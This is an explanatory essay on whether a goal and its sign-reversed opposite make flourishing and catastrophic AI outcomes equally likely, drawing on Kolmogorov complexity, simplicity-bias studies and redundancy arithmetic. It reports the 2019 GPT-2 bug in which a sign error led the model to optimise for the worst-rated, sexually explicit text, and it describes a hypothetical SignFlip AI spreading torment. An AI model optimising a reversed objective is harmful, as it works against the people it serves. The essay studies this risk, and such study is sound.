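# Does equal description length make heaven and hell equally likely outcomes of AI?

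## What does it mean for heaven and hell to have equal description length?

Researchers who study the long-term risks of AI often describe an AI system by its goal, then ask what the world would look like if the system pursued that goal very well. A goal that would lead to a flourishing world and one that would lead to a world of torment can differ only by a minus sign. Some people infer that the two worlds are about equally likely results of building powerful AI. Others infer that a small error could turn an AI built to share human values into one that pursues the opposite. Both inferences rely on a concept from computer science called description length. An object's description length is roughly the size of the shortest computer program that produces it.

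### Goals, reversed goals and three kinds of outcome

A value function, V, is a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are. An optimiser is a system that searches through its available actions and takes the ones that lead to the highest score.

Heaven, or a flourishing world, is an outcome near the best possible by human values, such as a great many people living long, free and varied lives. Hell is an outcome worse than everyone dying, with suffering on a vast scale, such as the same number of minds in permanent agony. The third outcome to consider is an empty world, which contains little or nothing good or bad. The standard example is a universe turned into paperclips by the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that does this because its goal gives weight to nothing else.

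Suppose V gives heaven 100 points, the empty world 0 and hell −100. The reversed rule, −V, gives hell 100 points and heaven −100. An optimiser for V steers towards heaven, and an equally capable optimiser for −V steers towards hell. The empty world scores 0 under both rules, so an optimiser would steer towards it only because of some error other than a reversal.

Some changes to the scores do not have this effect. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) study agents that collect rewards and punishments from an environment. They point out that an agent with perfect knowledge of how its environment assigns rewards would behave the same if every reward fell by the same amount, unless it could stop taking part, whereas a change of sign would generally change its behaviour. They also define the "dual" of an agent, which acts as the original would if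 it mistook punishments for rewards. The dual is as good at collecting punishments as the original is at collecting rewards, so reversing an optimiser's goal need not make it less capable.

### Description length

The description length of an object x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K(x), is the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of a string of 10,000 ones in *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2008). The instruction "print 1, ten thousand times" produces it, and the only part that grows with the string is the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits. A record of 10,000 fair coin tosses, by contrast, almost never has a description much shorter than itself.

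Conditional description length, K(y|x), is the number of extra bits needed to produce y when you already have x. Very different things can be close by this measure. *Normalized Information Distance* (Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues, 2008) compares a photograph with its negative. In black and white, the two differ at every pixel, but a very short program, "invert every pixel", turns either one into the other. Two things can also be close in only one direction. Turning the *Mona Lisa* into a blank canvas takes almost no instructions, but the reverse takes a full description of the painting. *Information Distance* (Bennett, Gács and colleagues, 2010) therefore measures the distance between two objects by the length of the shortest program that converts each into the other.

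A value function and its reversal are like the photograph and its negative, and the proof is short. For a function such as V, K(V) is the length of the shortest program that takes a description of an outcome and returns its score to any precision the user asks for. Take that program and add an instruction to change the sign of the result. The new program computes −V, and it is longer by some number of bits, c, that does not depend on V:

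K(−V) ≤ K(V) + c

Reversing the sign twice restores V, so the same reasoning gives K(V) ≤ K(−V) + c, and the two lengths differ by at most c. Given V, the extra instruction to reverse the sign is enough to produce −V, so K(−V|V) is also at most about c.

The size of c relative to K(V) depends on how complicated human values are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value*, holds that a goal that leads an AI to do the right things without further human advice must contain a lot of data. If he is right, adding the word "negate" increases the length of the description by only a tiny fraction.

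The value of K depends on the programming language, but a compiler of fixed size can translate programs between any two general-purpose languages, so their values of K never differ by more than a constant. Grünwald and Vitányi warn that, because of this dependence, saying that a particular object has complexity b means little on its own. Alexander and Hutter show that an object and its reversal can have equal complexity if the language is chosen suitably. Every program in their language has to begin with one of two keywords, POS or NEG, and swapping the keyword reverses all the rewards without making the program longer. But they designed the language to have this property. In an ordinary language, V or −V may have a slightly shorter description, and the proof above doesn't determine which.

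### From goals to worlds

Heaven and hell are worlds, and a world is a different object from a value function. Getting from one to the other takes two more ingredients. Let P be a program that encodes the laws of physics and the present state of the universe, and that lists every possible future history down to some fixed level of detail, so that the list is finite. Then the following instruction describes the best possible world under V: run P, score each history with V, and output the history with the highest score, taking the earliest on the list if there is a tie. Write s for the number of bits in the search instruction itself. Changing "highest" to "lowest" gives the worst possible world, at practically no cost. If w⁺ is the best world and w⁻ the worst, then, give or take a few bits,

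K(w⁺) ≤ K(V) + K(P) + s

K(w⁻) ≤ K(V) + K(P) + s

This is the precise content of the claim that heaven and hell have equal description length. The same ceiling applies to both.

K takes no account of computing time. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) quotes Andrei Kolmogorov's 1965 remark that some objects have very short programs but can be recovered from them only by unrealistically long computations. It also gives Leonard Adleman's example of "the largest prime factor of 2¹³⁶ + 1", a short description of a number that takes a lot of work to find. The ideal program scores every possible history of the universe, which would take far more computation than is feasible. A real AI has to reach its outcomes with less computation, and its method may have no counterpart to the single word that separates w⁺ from w⁻ in the ideal program.

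V and −V differ by a few bits, as do the two search programs, but the two worlds may differ by many more. Someone who had only a complete record of w⁺ would have to work out V from that record before using it to find w⁻, and working out V could take nearly as many bits as writing it from scratch.

### Two arguments

The first inference, the equal-length argument, runs as follows.

1. The best and the worst world under V have descriptions of about the same length.
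2. Outcomes with descriptions of the same length are equally probable.
3. Therefore heaven and hell are about equally probable outcomes of AI.

The closeness argument is about an AI whose builders are trying to give it good values.

1. −V is only a few bits away from V.
2. People who try to give an AI the goal V are likely to miss by a little.
3. A small miss is likely to land on a goal that is a few bits away from V, such as −V.
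4. Therefore an AI aimed at heaven is likely to land in hell.

The scenario that best fits the closeness argument is SignFlip, by Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering on his website Reducing Suffering. He assumes for the sake of the example that humanity has a single coherent value function, V. An AI contains a perfect representation of V, and its makers tell it to maximise V. A cosmic ray then strikes the hardware and flips the sign of the function, so the AI maximises −V instead. It spreads through every galaxy within its reach and fills them with torment, death and whatever else people regard as evil. The result is worse the better its makers specified V, because the AI can minimise V more exactly. Tomasik classes this as a near miss, meaning an AI whose values are almost but not quite the intended ones.

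He presents SignFlip as a toy example and says error-correcting memory would protect against cosmic rays. He is slightly more worried that a person might get a minus sign wrong. He compares this to the theft of emails from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. Podesta received a message, purportedly from Google, about an attempt to break into his account. Charles Delavan, an aide, replied that the message was "legitimate" and that Podesta should change his password. Delavan later told *The New York Times* that he had meant to type "illegitimate". Leaving out two letters made the reply harmful, whereas pure gibberish would have done no harm.

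Such cases have led people to worry about AI. The forum thread *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* begins with a reader who had learned of a real sign error in a language-model experiment at OpenAI and wondered whether anyone could still call the chance of hell very small. "Hyperexistential" is Yudkowsky's term for AI outcomes worse than quick extinction. One reply identifies an assumption behind SignFlip, that everything about the AI is nearly perfect except for one bit. The AI must already have an accurate V and optimise well, and the fault must change only the sign.

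### Length, number and chance

Both arguments conflate the length of a description, the number of worlds that fit it, and the chance that a given process produces one of those worlds. A hundred coin tosses are enough to show that these three quantities differ.

For 100 coin tosses, "all heads" and "all tails" have descriptions of practically the same length, and swapping heads and tails converts one sequence into the other, much as negation converts V into −V. Each description fits exactly one sequence. If the coin is fair, the two sequences are equally likely. If it lands heads two times out of three, all heads is 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as likely as all tails, although their descriptions have not changed. "Between 40 and 60 heads" is also a short description, but more than 10³⁰ sequences fit it, and a fair coin produces one of them about 96 per cent of the time.

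Kolmogorov's two-part description, which Semenov and colleagues explain in detail, makes precise the difference between the length of a set's description and the number of its members. It describes an object x by first describing a set A that contains x, which takes K(A) bits, and then giving x's position in the list of A's members, which takes log₂ of the number of members. A set can have a very short description and so many members that singling out any one of them takes many more bits.

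Heaven and hell, as people ordinarily use the words, are sets of this sort. Given V, it is easy to write down "every history that scores above 90 under V" and "every history that scores below −90". The equal lengths of these descriptions don't determine how many histories fit each one. Negation pairs every value function with exactly one opposite, but that doesn't pair every good world with a bad one. Suppose V counts paperclips. A universe packed with paperclips gets the top score, and almost every other arrangement of matter gets the bottom score, zero. V and −V still match in length to within c bits, but very few worlds maximize V, while nearly all worlds maximize −V.

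The probability of each outcome depends on the process that produces the AI, specifically on its error distribution, the probabilities with which it turns an intended goal into each possible wrong goal. In one idealised process, a universal computer runs random bits as its program, and description length does fix the probability of an output up to a constant factor (the coding theorem). Premise 2 of the equal-length argument requires some reason to think that AI development resembles that process. Even if heaven and hell were equally likely, each might have a one-in-a-trillion chance, with empty worlds having the remaining probability.

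The gap in the closeness argument is at premise 3. The reversed goal, −V, is a few bits from V, but as many as a million different goals could lie within 20 bits of V, since there can be that many distinct programs of that length. To reverse the goal, an error that moves it by 20 bits or fewer would have to produce −V rather than any of the others. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky proposes that designers keep AI systems far from any design that would produce hell, but he grants that closeness alone is often harmless. A calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very close in design to one that gets −34. People don't worry about this, because engineers prevent the particular errors that lead from one to the other.

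### Could hell have the shorter description?

Premise 1 of the equal-length argument is also weaker than it looks, because the two inequalities for w⁺ and w⁻ are only upper bounds. They guarantee that a program of a certain length exists, but a much shorter one might also exist.

A repetitive world is the obvious candidate for a shorter program, for the same reason that 10,000 ones have a short description. Two examples are hedonium, an arrangement of the universe's resources that yields as much pleasure as possible, and dolorium, the equivalent for pain. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Hedonium* credits Carl Shulman with introducing both terms in a 2012 essay. If dolorium consists of one painful state copied repeatedly, a program for it needs the physics, a description of that state and an instruction to repeat it. It can leave out everything V contains about friendship, freedom, beauty or knowledge.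 Such a universe might not be the worst one under V, but it would certainly be a hell.

Most people's idea of heaven does not compress so well. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* describes an AI with every human value except novelty, which might produce a future in which everyone replays one optimal experience forever. People who find that future unacceptable think a flourishing world has to be varied in the right ways, and specifying those ways may take much of V. K(w⁺) could then be near the ceiling, with the simplest hells far below it.

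But this depends on V. A hedonist, for whom only pleasure and pain count, may regard hedonium as the best possible world, and hedonium is as repetitive as dolorium. Someone who thinks that suffering counts against a world and nothing counts in its favour must rank an empty world as high as any other. An empty world can have a shorter description than any hell, so for that person heaven is simpler than hell.

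A related dispute concerns how much pleasure and pain a given amount of energy could produce. Shulman's default guess is that the best hardware for each would yield the same number of units per joule. Simon Knutsson (2017) replies that it is unclear what a unit of pleasure or pain would be, or whether sums of them mean anything. He adds that even if Shulman were right about energy efficiency, hardware that produces pain might be cheaper or easier to create. This engineering point bears more directly on probability than on description length, but it suggests that the symmetry between plus and minus is a weak reason to treat the two as equal once someone has to build them.

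No calculation will settle which description is shorter, because K is uncomputable. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that a procedure can find ever shorter programs for an object, but in general it cannot determine when it is close to the shortest. If the simplest hells are simpler than any heaven, though, setting the odds by description length makes hell more likely than heaven, so the equal-length argument's own rule contradicts its conclusion that they are equally likely. The closeness argument would be unaffected, because it depends on K(−V|V), which stays at a few bits whatever the two worlds look like.

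## When does description length determine probability?

The equal-length argument assumes that outcomes with descriptions of the same length are equally probable. This is roughly true of one process, a universal computer running a program generated by coin tosses. In many other processes, outcomes with long descriptions are still improbable, but outcomes with short descriptions can be improbable too.

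### Random bits as a program

Consider a computer that can run any program. It reads its program one bit at a time, and a coin toss supplies each bit. It also recognises where a program ends, so no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. Vitányi (2012), in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability*, explains why this last condition is necessary: without it, the probabilities of all the programs would add up to infinity. Write P(x) for the chance that the computer outputs x and halts. The resulting distribution over outputs is the universal prior, and Leonid Levin's coding theorem of 1974 connects it to description length:

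P(x) = 2^(−K(x)+O(1))

Here O(1) stands for a number of bits that may vary from one output to another but never exceeds a fixed limit.

P(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)) because the shortest program for x is a string of K(x) bits, and the first K(x) coin tosses match it with probability 2^(−K(x)). Any other program that outputs x only adds to P(x).

The other half of the theorem limits how much those additional programs can add to an output's probability. Even many long programs cannot make an output likely if it has no short one. The proof works by converting a high probability into a short description. A standard coding method assigns an output with probability P a codeword of about log₂(1/P) bits, so likelier outputs get shorter codewords. A fixed program can construct such a code by running all possible programs in parallel and counting their outputs. That fixed program, followed by the codeword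 for x, is a program for x. K(x) therefore cannot exceed log₂(1/P(x)) by more than a constant.

The preference for simple outputs comes from running the coin tosses as a program on a computer. If you instead treat N coin tosses as the output itself, every string of N bits is equally likely. Few strings have short programs, so the chance of getting one with a program of N − 20 bits or fewer is at most about one in 500,000, by a counting argument in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025).

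The O(1) term matters most when two descriptions are almost equally long. Suppose it is 10 bits. If one output's description is 1,000 bits longer than another's, those 10 bits make little difference to odds of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to one. But the descriptions of V and −V differ by a few bits at most, so their odds depend almost entirely on the constant. Ten bits could make one of them 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely as the other. Which one is more likely depends on the computer. As Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis (2026) note in *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly*, replacing one universal computer with another can change the probabilities by a constant factor. In Alexander and Hutter's language with the keywords POS and NEG, V and −V are exactly equally likely.

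Even exact equality would not make either goal likely. Suppose V takes 1,000 bits to describe and the goal of maximising paperclips takes 100. Up to the constant, a random program is then 2⁹⁰⁰, or about 10²⁷¹, times as likely to produce the paperclip goal as to produce V, and the same goes for −V.

The closeness argument has its own version of the theorem. Give the computer x in advance, then run random bits as before. The chance that it outputs y is

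P(y|x) = 2^(−K(y|x)+O(1))

The lower bound again comes from the chance of randomly generating the shortest program that turns x into y. If turning V into −V takes 20 bits, a computer that runs random programs on V will output −V at least once in about a million attempts, on average. So if errors are like random programs acting on a correct goal, there is some reason to worry.

But the result depends on what "given x" means. Vitányi proves it for a computer that has x on an extra tape. He also proves that it fails under the textbook definition of conditional probability, which amounts to letting the computer output random pairs and keeping only the runs where a particular member of the pair is x.

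### What holds for other processes

In *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022) ask whether a real process to which someone wants to apply the coding theorem is as powerful as a universal computer and, if so, whether it runs random programs. A desktop computer with enough memory is as powerful as a universal computer. But if someone uses it to predict the shapes of random RNA molecules, it runs one fixed program on random data. Nobody expects it to print the digits of π, although a short program for them exists. Similarly, the computers that train AI systems could run any program, but they run a particular training algorithm on data that developers chose.

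For processes like these, only the upper half of the theorem survives, and in a weaker form:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x)−b)

P(x) is now the chance that a random input to the process produces x. K(x) is an estimate of x's description length, usually based on how well x compresses. The constants a and b depend on the process but not on x, and a is positive. Researchers call this pattern simplicity bias and have found it in systems including molecules, differential equations and models of financial markets.

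The upper bound holds because a simple process can add little information, so a complex output must get most of its information from the input. This fixes many of the input's bits, so few inputs can produce that output. The lower bound may not hold, because its proof requires the shortest program for x to be among the possible inputs. A process that accepts only RNA sequences cannot run that program, and it may be unable to produce some simple outputs.

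RNA shapes with the same estimated complexity can have very different probabilities. An RNA molecule is a chain of units called nucleotides, and it folds into a shape that depends on their sequence. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2019) compares two symmetric shapes that 15-nucleotide chains can take. Both have an estimated complexity of 21.4 bits, but a random sequence is about 560 times as likely to fold into one as into the other. The rarer shape has several single bonds, which are physically hard to make, and only specially ordered sequences fold into it.

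They also show that all the outputs whose probability is at least Δ bits below the bound have a combined probability of no more than about 2^(1−Δ), up to a constant factor. For Δ = 10 this is 0.2 per cent. There can be many such outputs, but random inputs seldom produce them. So P(x) is probably near the bound if a random input produced x, but it may be anywhere below the bound if you chose x for some other reason.

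A process can also satisfy the bound without making simple outputs more likely. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) examines the logistic map, a one-line formula that produces steady or chaotic sequences depending on a parameter, μ. Simple patterns were the most likely when the researchers drew μ at random between 0 and 4, but all patterns were about equally likely when they fixed μ at 4. Even when each simple output is much more likely than each complex one, a process may still produce complex outputs most of the time, because there are far more of them.

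### Equal complexity, unequal probability

Alaskandarani and Dingle measured how closely complexity and probability are related in four systems. The first is a finite-state transducer, a very limited kind of computer, which turned random bits into 30-bit outputs. The second is a collection of World Bank time series. The researchers converted each series into 16 bits, writing 1 for each value above the series' average and 0 for each value below it. The third is a program that predicted the folded shapes of a million random RNA sequences, each 35 units long. The fourth is a set of polynomial curves with random coefficients, which the researchers recorded as sequences of rises and falls.

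In all four, the most probable outputs at each level of complexity had probabilities near the upper bound, while others of the same complexity ranged far below it. The range was widest among the simplest outputs. In the transducer, the minimum probability was the same at nearly every level of complexity, about one in 100 million.

The researchers then tested how often complexity alone identifies the more likely of two outputs. They drew 10,000 pairs from each system and predicted that the simpler output in each pair was more likely, guessing at random if the two were equally complex. Guessing at random every time would be right half the time. In one version of the test, they drew pairs by feeding random inputs to the system, so probable outputs came up more often. In the other, they chose uniformly from the list of outputs.

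| System | Correct, sampling by probability | Correct, sampling uniformly |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-state transducer | 79% | 63% |
| World Bank time series | 81% | 80% |
| RNA shapes | 78% | 71% |
| Polynomial curves | 82% | 73% |

The uniform figures are probably too high for every system except the transducer, because the researchers sampled only some of the other systems' possible outputs and mostly missed the rare ones.

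Uniform sampling is the closer analogy for heaven and hell. People single out those two outcomes for how good or bad they would be, and nobody has drawn them from a series of AI projects. The transducer's 63 per cent is therefore a better guide than the figures around 80, but even that figure comes from pairs that mostly differed in complexity. When two outputs have the same complexity, the method amounts to a random guess. Such ties were common in the experiment, but two outputs rarely had exactly the same probability.

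Some of the spread may come from the measurement, since a measure with only a few possible values groups together outputs whose true complexities differ. But much of it comes from which outputs each system can easily produce. Among the World Bank series, a run of zeros followed by a run of ones was about 1,000 times as likely as a run of ones with a single zero in the middle, although the two had the same estimated complexity. Any steadily growing quantity produces the first pattern, since it begins below its average and ends above it. The second requires one very low value in a long stretch of high ones. Outputs that alternated often also tended to be rare in the World Bank data, the transducer and RNA. The number 0.123456789101112..., which lists the whole numbers in order, is even simpler to describe, but it is hard to think of a natural process that would produce it.

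The case nearest to V and −V is a binary string and its flipped copy, in which every 0 becomes a 1 and every 1 a 0. All the common measures give 010110 and 101001 the same complexity. In the transducer, however, outputs with more ones were exponentially less likely. Among its simplest outputs, the correlation between probability and the number of ones was −0.95. RNA shapes had a less regular bias in the same direction, while the World Bank series and the polynomials had no consistent bias toward either symbol. The coin that lands heads two times out of three is an extreme case, since its most and least likely sequences, all heads and all tails, are also its simplest. Whether a process makes two opposites equally likely depends on how the process works, so you can't tell from the lengths of their descriptions.

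Whether description length predicts probability also depends on the language used to describe the outputs. Agrawal and colleagues simulated cubes that stick together according to rules about which faces match, and sampled as many as a billion sets of rules. They measured a structure's complexity by the least information needed to specify rules that build it, and found that probability fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. By their measure, a straight row of four cubes is substantially more complex than a square of four, although the two have the same symmetry, because the square can reuse the same kind of cube more effectively. In ordinary English, the row is at least as easy to describe. For an AI system, the comparable measure would be the size of the change to its code, data or network that reverses its goal. That change could be large even though a person can describe the reversal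 in one word.

### Small changes to an existing design

Mutation provides a test of the closeness argument, because it makes a small random change to a design that already exists. Let x be the shape that a gene produces and y some other shape. Dingle, Novev and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting phenotype transition probabilities via conditional algorithmic probability approximations*, derived a bound on the chance that one random mutation turns x into y:

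P(x→y) ≤ 2^(−aK(y|x)−b)

They estimated K(y|x) by subtracting the compressed length of x from the compressed length of x and y together. The estimate is low if y resembles x. It is also low if y is very simple, whatever x is.

For their first test, the researchers took the shape of a random RNA molecule 40 units long and generated many other sequences that fold into the same shape. They changed one unit at random in each and used a standard program to predict the new shape. The most likely result was the original shape, so many mutations had no effect. Among the other shapes, the highest probability at each distance from the original fell exponentially as the distance grew, at close to the predicted rate. The new shape's complexity alone was a poor predictor of its probability, so its relation to the original shape did matter. When the researchers guessed that the closer of two shapes was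 more likely, they were right 86 per cent of the time if they sampled shapes by probability and 79 per cent if they sampled uniformly. They repeated the test on a 20-unit fragment of a human antibody that neutralises the virus behind COVID-19 and got 79 and 77 per cent.

These results support part of the closeness argument, because small random changes do tend to lead to nearby outcomes. But many nearby shapes were still rare, including several RNA shapes with an estimated distance of zero from the original. Dingle and colleagues attribute this to the coarseness of their estimate and to the constants it leaves out. Both problems are worst at distances of a few bits, such as the distance between V and −V.

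In RNA and short proteins, the connection between gene and shape is fairly direct. Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, therefore tried the bound on five more demanding models:

- a simulation of a cell's daily chemical rhythm, with 15 adjustable parameters
- an abstract network of genes, which multiplies a string of 15 bits by a random matrix
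- a model of how seals' teeth develop, with complexity measured first by the number of cusps (the points of the tooth) and then by the number of surface patches that face different ways
- square tiles that assemble themselves into flat shapes
- a simplified protein that folds on a grid.

For each starting shape, they checked for three levels of success. Level I requires only that probability tends to fall as K(y|x) rises. Level II also requires the highest probabilities to fall along a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, as the bound implies. Level III also requires the slope of that line to match the theory's prediction. In the table below, the figures for Levels II and III are shares of the starting shapes that passed the previous level.

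| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily rhythm | 95% | 79% | 63% |
| Gene network | 88% | 54% | 68% |
| Teeth, by cusps | 92% | 100% | 91% |
| Teeth, by surface patches | 92% | 83% | 67% |
| Tiles | 39% | 28% | 28% |
| Simplified protein | 49% | 47% | 94% |

The tooth model, the most realistic of the five, did best. The 94 per cent for the simplified protein means little because its data fell into two clusters with nothing between them, and Dingle and colleagues consider the data inconclusive. In the gene network, most starting shapes passed Level I, but the average correlation was only −0.21. The Level III success rates also depend on the weighting. Giving every gene sequence equal weight, instead of every shape, lowers them from 63 to 14 per cent for the daily rhythm and from 28 to 6 per cent for the tiles. Predicting the slope requires a good estimate of how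 many different shapes a mutation can reach, which is often hard to obtain.

In these systems, a short distance allows a high probability but does not guarantee one. If reversing V takes five bits, and a and b have their default values of 1 and 0, the chance that a random error produces −V is at most 1 in 32. The bound would also hold if that chance were one in a billion or zero. Roughly the same limit applies to other goals a short distance from V, such as one that scores every outcome zero.

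### From molecules to goals

The molecular results refute premise 2 of the equal-length argument as a general rule. This holds even if AI development doesn't resemble RNA folding, because one process in which equally simple outcomes have very different probabilities is a counterexample. It is less clear whether we can learn anything useful about errors in AI from the upper bound.

Dingle and colleagues expect the conditional bound to apply beyond biology, for example to genetic programming, in which computer programs evolve through random edits. The nearest equivalent in an AI project would be a random change to a few characters of the code that defines a goal. Real mistakes are less random. A programmer is much more likely to confuse two similar function names than to replace one with an arbitrary string. The accuracy figures of around 80 per cent come from uniformly random mutations, and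 there is no reason to expect the same for programmers' errors.

The process itself must also be simple. In its full form, the 2022 bound by Dingle and colleagues uses the number of bits needed to produce y given both x and the process. The process drops out of the formula only if its own description is short. An arbitrarily complex process can give any outcome any probability. Training a modern AI system is far from simple in this sense, because the process includes the training data, which contain an enormous amount of information, much of it about what people want and fear. A goal that would take many bits to write from scratch might take only a few given the data. Human values and their reverse could therefore both be much more likely results than their complexity suggests. Common kinds of neural network favour simple functions, as *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes,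 but that bias is a property of a particular learning set-up, so what counts as simple may differ between set-ups.

The experiments also leave out selection. Studies of developing teeth find that mutations are more likely to simplify a tooth than to make it more complex, yet Dingle and colleagues cite evidence that teeth have become more complex in most groups of mammals. The demands of diet seem to have outweighed the bias in the mutations. Developers also keep some versions of a system and discard others, so the chance that a finished system has a reversed goal depends both on how often errors reverse the goal and on whether the developers' tests would catch the reversal.

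## How likely is an accident that reverses a goal?

Engineers can make a reversal thousands of times more or less likely by changing how a system stores and reads its goal, even though turning a description of V into one of −V still takes the same few bits.

### A goal stored in 101 bits

Suppose a computer stores an AI's goal as 101 bits. One is a sign bit, which sets whether the AI maximises or minimises its score. The other 100 are content bits, which specify what earns a high score. Each bit independently has a 0.001 chance of flipping. Suppose also that any error in the content bits leads to an empty world, whatever the sign. Some content errors might really lead to suffering, but this assumption isolates the risk from the sign bit.

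The AI pursues V if no bit flips, which has probability 0.999¹⁰¹, or 0.904. It pursues −V if only the sign bit flips, which has probability 0.001 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 0.0009. Otherwise, at least one content bit flips, which has probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 0.095. An empty world is therefore about 105 times as likely as hell, and heaven is 999 times as likely as hell.

V and −V have equally long descriptions here, but heaven and hell would be equally likely only if the sign bit were wrong half the time. The closeness of −V to V doesn't make them equally likely either. Of the 101 possible single-bit errors, all equally likely and equally close to V, only one reverses the goal.

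The universal prior makes a reversal much more likely. Suppose errors were random programs acting on the correct goal. A program that reverses the goal needs only an instruction such as "negate". A program that flips one content bit needs an instruction and the position of the bit, which takes another log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits to specify among 100. If the two instructions are equally long, each content error is a hundredth as likely as a reversal, so a reversal is as likely as all 100 single content errors combined. With independent bit flips, a reversal was 100 times less likely than those errors combined. A cosmic ray is no more likely to hit the sign bit than any other bit, because no program has to specify which bit it hits.

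If the AI instead stores three copies of the sign bit and follows the majority, its goal is reversed only if at least two copies flip. With p = 0.001, the chance of that is 3p² − 2p³, or about 3 in a million, so the risk has fallen by a factor of more than 300. Yet the distance from V to −V has hardly changed. "Negate" still turns one into the other, and even counting stored bits, the number that must flip has only risen from one to two.

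Next, suppose that engineers rewrite the code that reads the vote, and the rewrite has a 0.01 chance of swapping the meanings of "maximise" and "minimise". Neither the three copies nor any number of extra ones would protect against this mistake, because it reverses all of them at once. The AI would have the wrong sign about 1 time in 100, ten times as often as with a single unprotected bit.

Redundancy protects against independent errors, but many software errors aren't independent. Anirandis, a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, cites an example from another user, Gwern, in which a programmer changes the meaning of a true-or-false setting in a database but doesn't update every program that reads it. A system that is still learning then starts to lower the measure it is supposed to raise.

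### The sign error in GPT-2

A mistake of this kind happened at OpenAI in 2019. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. People read four possible continuations and picked the best. The researchers used these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any continuation a score, r. They then adjusted GPT-2 by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to write text that scored highly.

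Maximising r alone doesn't work. In a trial with an automatic score for sentiment, the model ended up writing strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the original GPT-2, and trained the model to maximise

R = r − βD

D is the logarithm of π/ρ, where π is the probability the model being trained assigns to a text and ρ is the probability the original GPT-2 assigns to it. The average of D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

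A refactor, a rewrite of code meant to leave its behaviour unchanged, flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues note that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The resulting model optimized for negative sentiment while keeping to natural language. Both flips mattered, as the four possible combinations of signs show.

| Quantity the model maximises | Likely result |
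|---|---|
| r − βD | Happy, natural text (the intention) |
| −r + βD | Incoherent text, because the model gains by straying from natural language |
| r + βD | Incoherent text, for the same reason |
| −r − βD | Natural text of the kind people rated worst (the net effect of the bug) |

The second row is the exact reverse of R. The penalty has to change sign again to produce the last row, so the account makes most sense if the bug reversed the penalty twice, once along with the whole reward and once separately.

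The difference between those two rows also follows from the mathematics. With the intended signs, the ideal model writes each text with a probability proportional to ρ × e^(r/β), so it favours text that is both natural and highly rated. After the bug, the probability is proportional to ρ × e^(−r/β), so the ideal model favours text that is natural but poorly rated. If R itself had changed sign, the best strategy would have been to always write the single text with the highest value of −r − β log ρ, which the original GPT-2 would almost never have written.

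The instructions to the human raters determined which natural text counted as worst. Raters were told to treat sexually explicit or offensive content as strongly negative, even in a continuation with a positive attitude. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the passage it had to continue was innocent. The instruction meant to prevent such text now described precisely what the model was rewarded for producing, much as a better specification of V makes the outcome worse in Tomasik's SignFlip.

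OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) calls the result "maximally bad output" rather than gibberish. The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They suggest that letting any rater halt the run could have prevented it, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets assembly-line workers stop production.

### What the GPT-2 case adds to the example

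In the 101-bit example, reversing the whole goal leads to hell. In the GPT-2 case, reversing the whole objective would have led to gibberish, a text generator's closest equivalent to an empty world. The output was coherent and bad because the reversal affected the part of the objective that came from human preferences but not the part that kept the text natural. An AI's training objective usually includes terms like the latter, which nobody values for their own sake. Dach, in *All of Dach's Comments + Replies*, mentions another such term, the bonus that many learning systems get for exploring. Without it, they often get stuck on mediocre strategies, so a bug that reversed only this bonus would probably leave the system incompetent. Sign errors can therefore occur in many places, but few of them would leave an AI both capable and opposed to V.

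A single refactor caused both reversals in the GPT-2 bug. If they had been independent errors, the bug would have been very unlikely. For example, if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, both would occur together one time in a million.

Sign errors are also a more natural mistake than a random change to a program. Much training software minimises a quantity called a loss, while reinforcement learning maximises a reward, so programmers regularly have to add a minus sign to turn one into the other. The paper by Ziegler and colleagues seems to be missing one. Its printed "loss" for the reward model is the average logarithm of the probability given to the continuation that people chose, so minimising it would train the reward model to give people's favourites the lowest scores. The software evidently had the sign right here, since 88 per cent of the time raters preferred the tuned model's happy continuations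 to the original model's.

This evidence is not enough to estimate how often accidents reverse a goal. OpenAI published one case, and nobody knows how many similar rewrites went well, or how many sign errors researchers fixed within minutes and never wrote up. The case shows that a reversal can last through a whole training run at a leading laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about hell, because the model could only write an obscene sentence or two.

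In a well-known case from 2022, a company that made drug-discovery software deliberately set it to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours, the software had found one of the most potent chemical warfare agents known, along with many candidates that it predicted would be even deadlier. Because the reversal was deliberate, it isn't evidence of how often accidents happen, but it shows that a reversal can be effective when a system already has an accurate model of what people want to avoid.

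### Estimates of the probability

In 2020, Anirandis started a LessWrong thread about whether a bug like the one in GPT-2 could lead to hell. Several participants gave estimates, two of which differ by a factor of more than 30.

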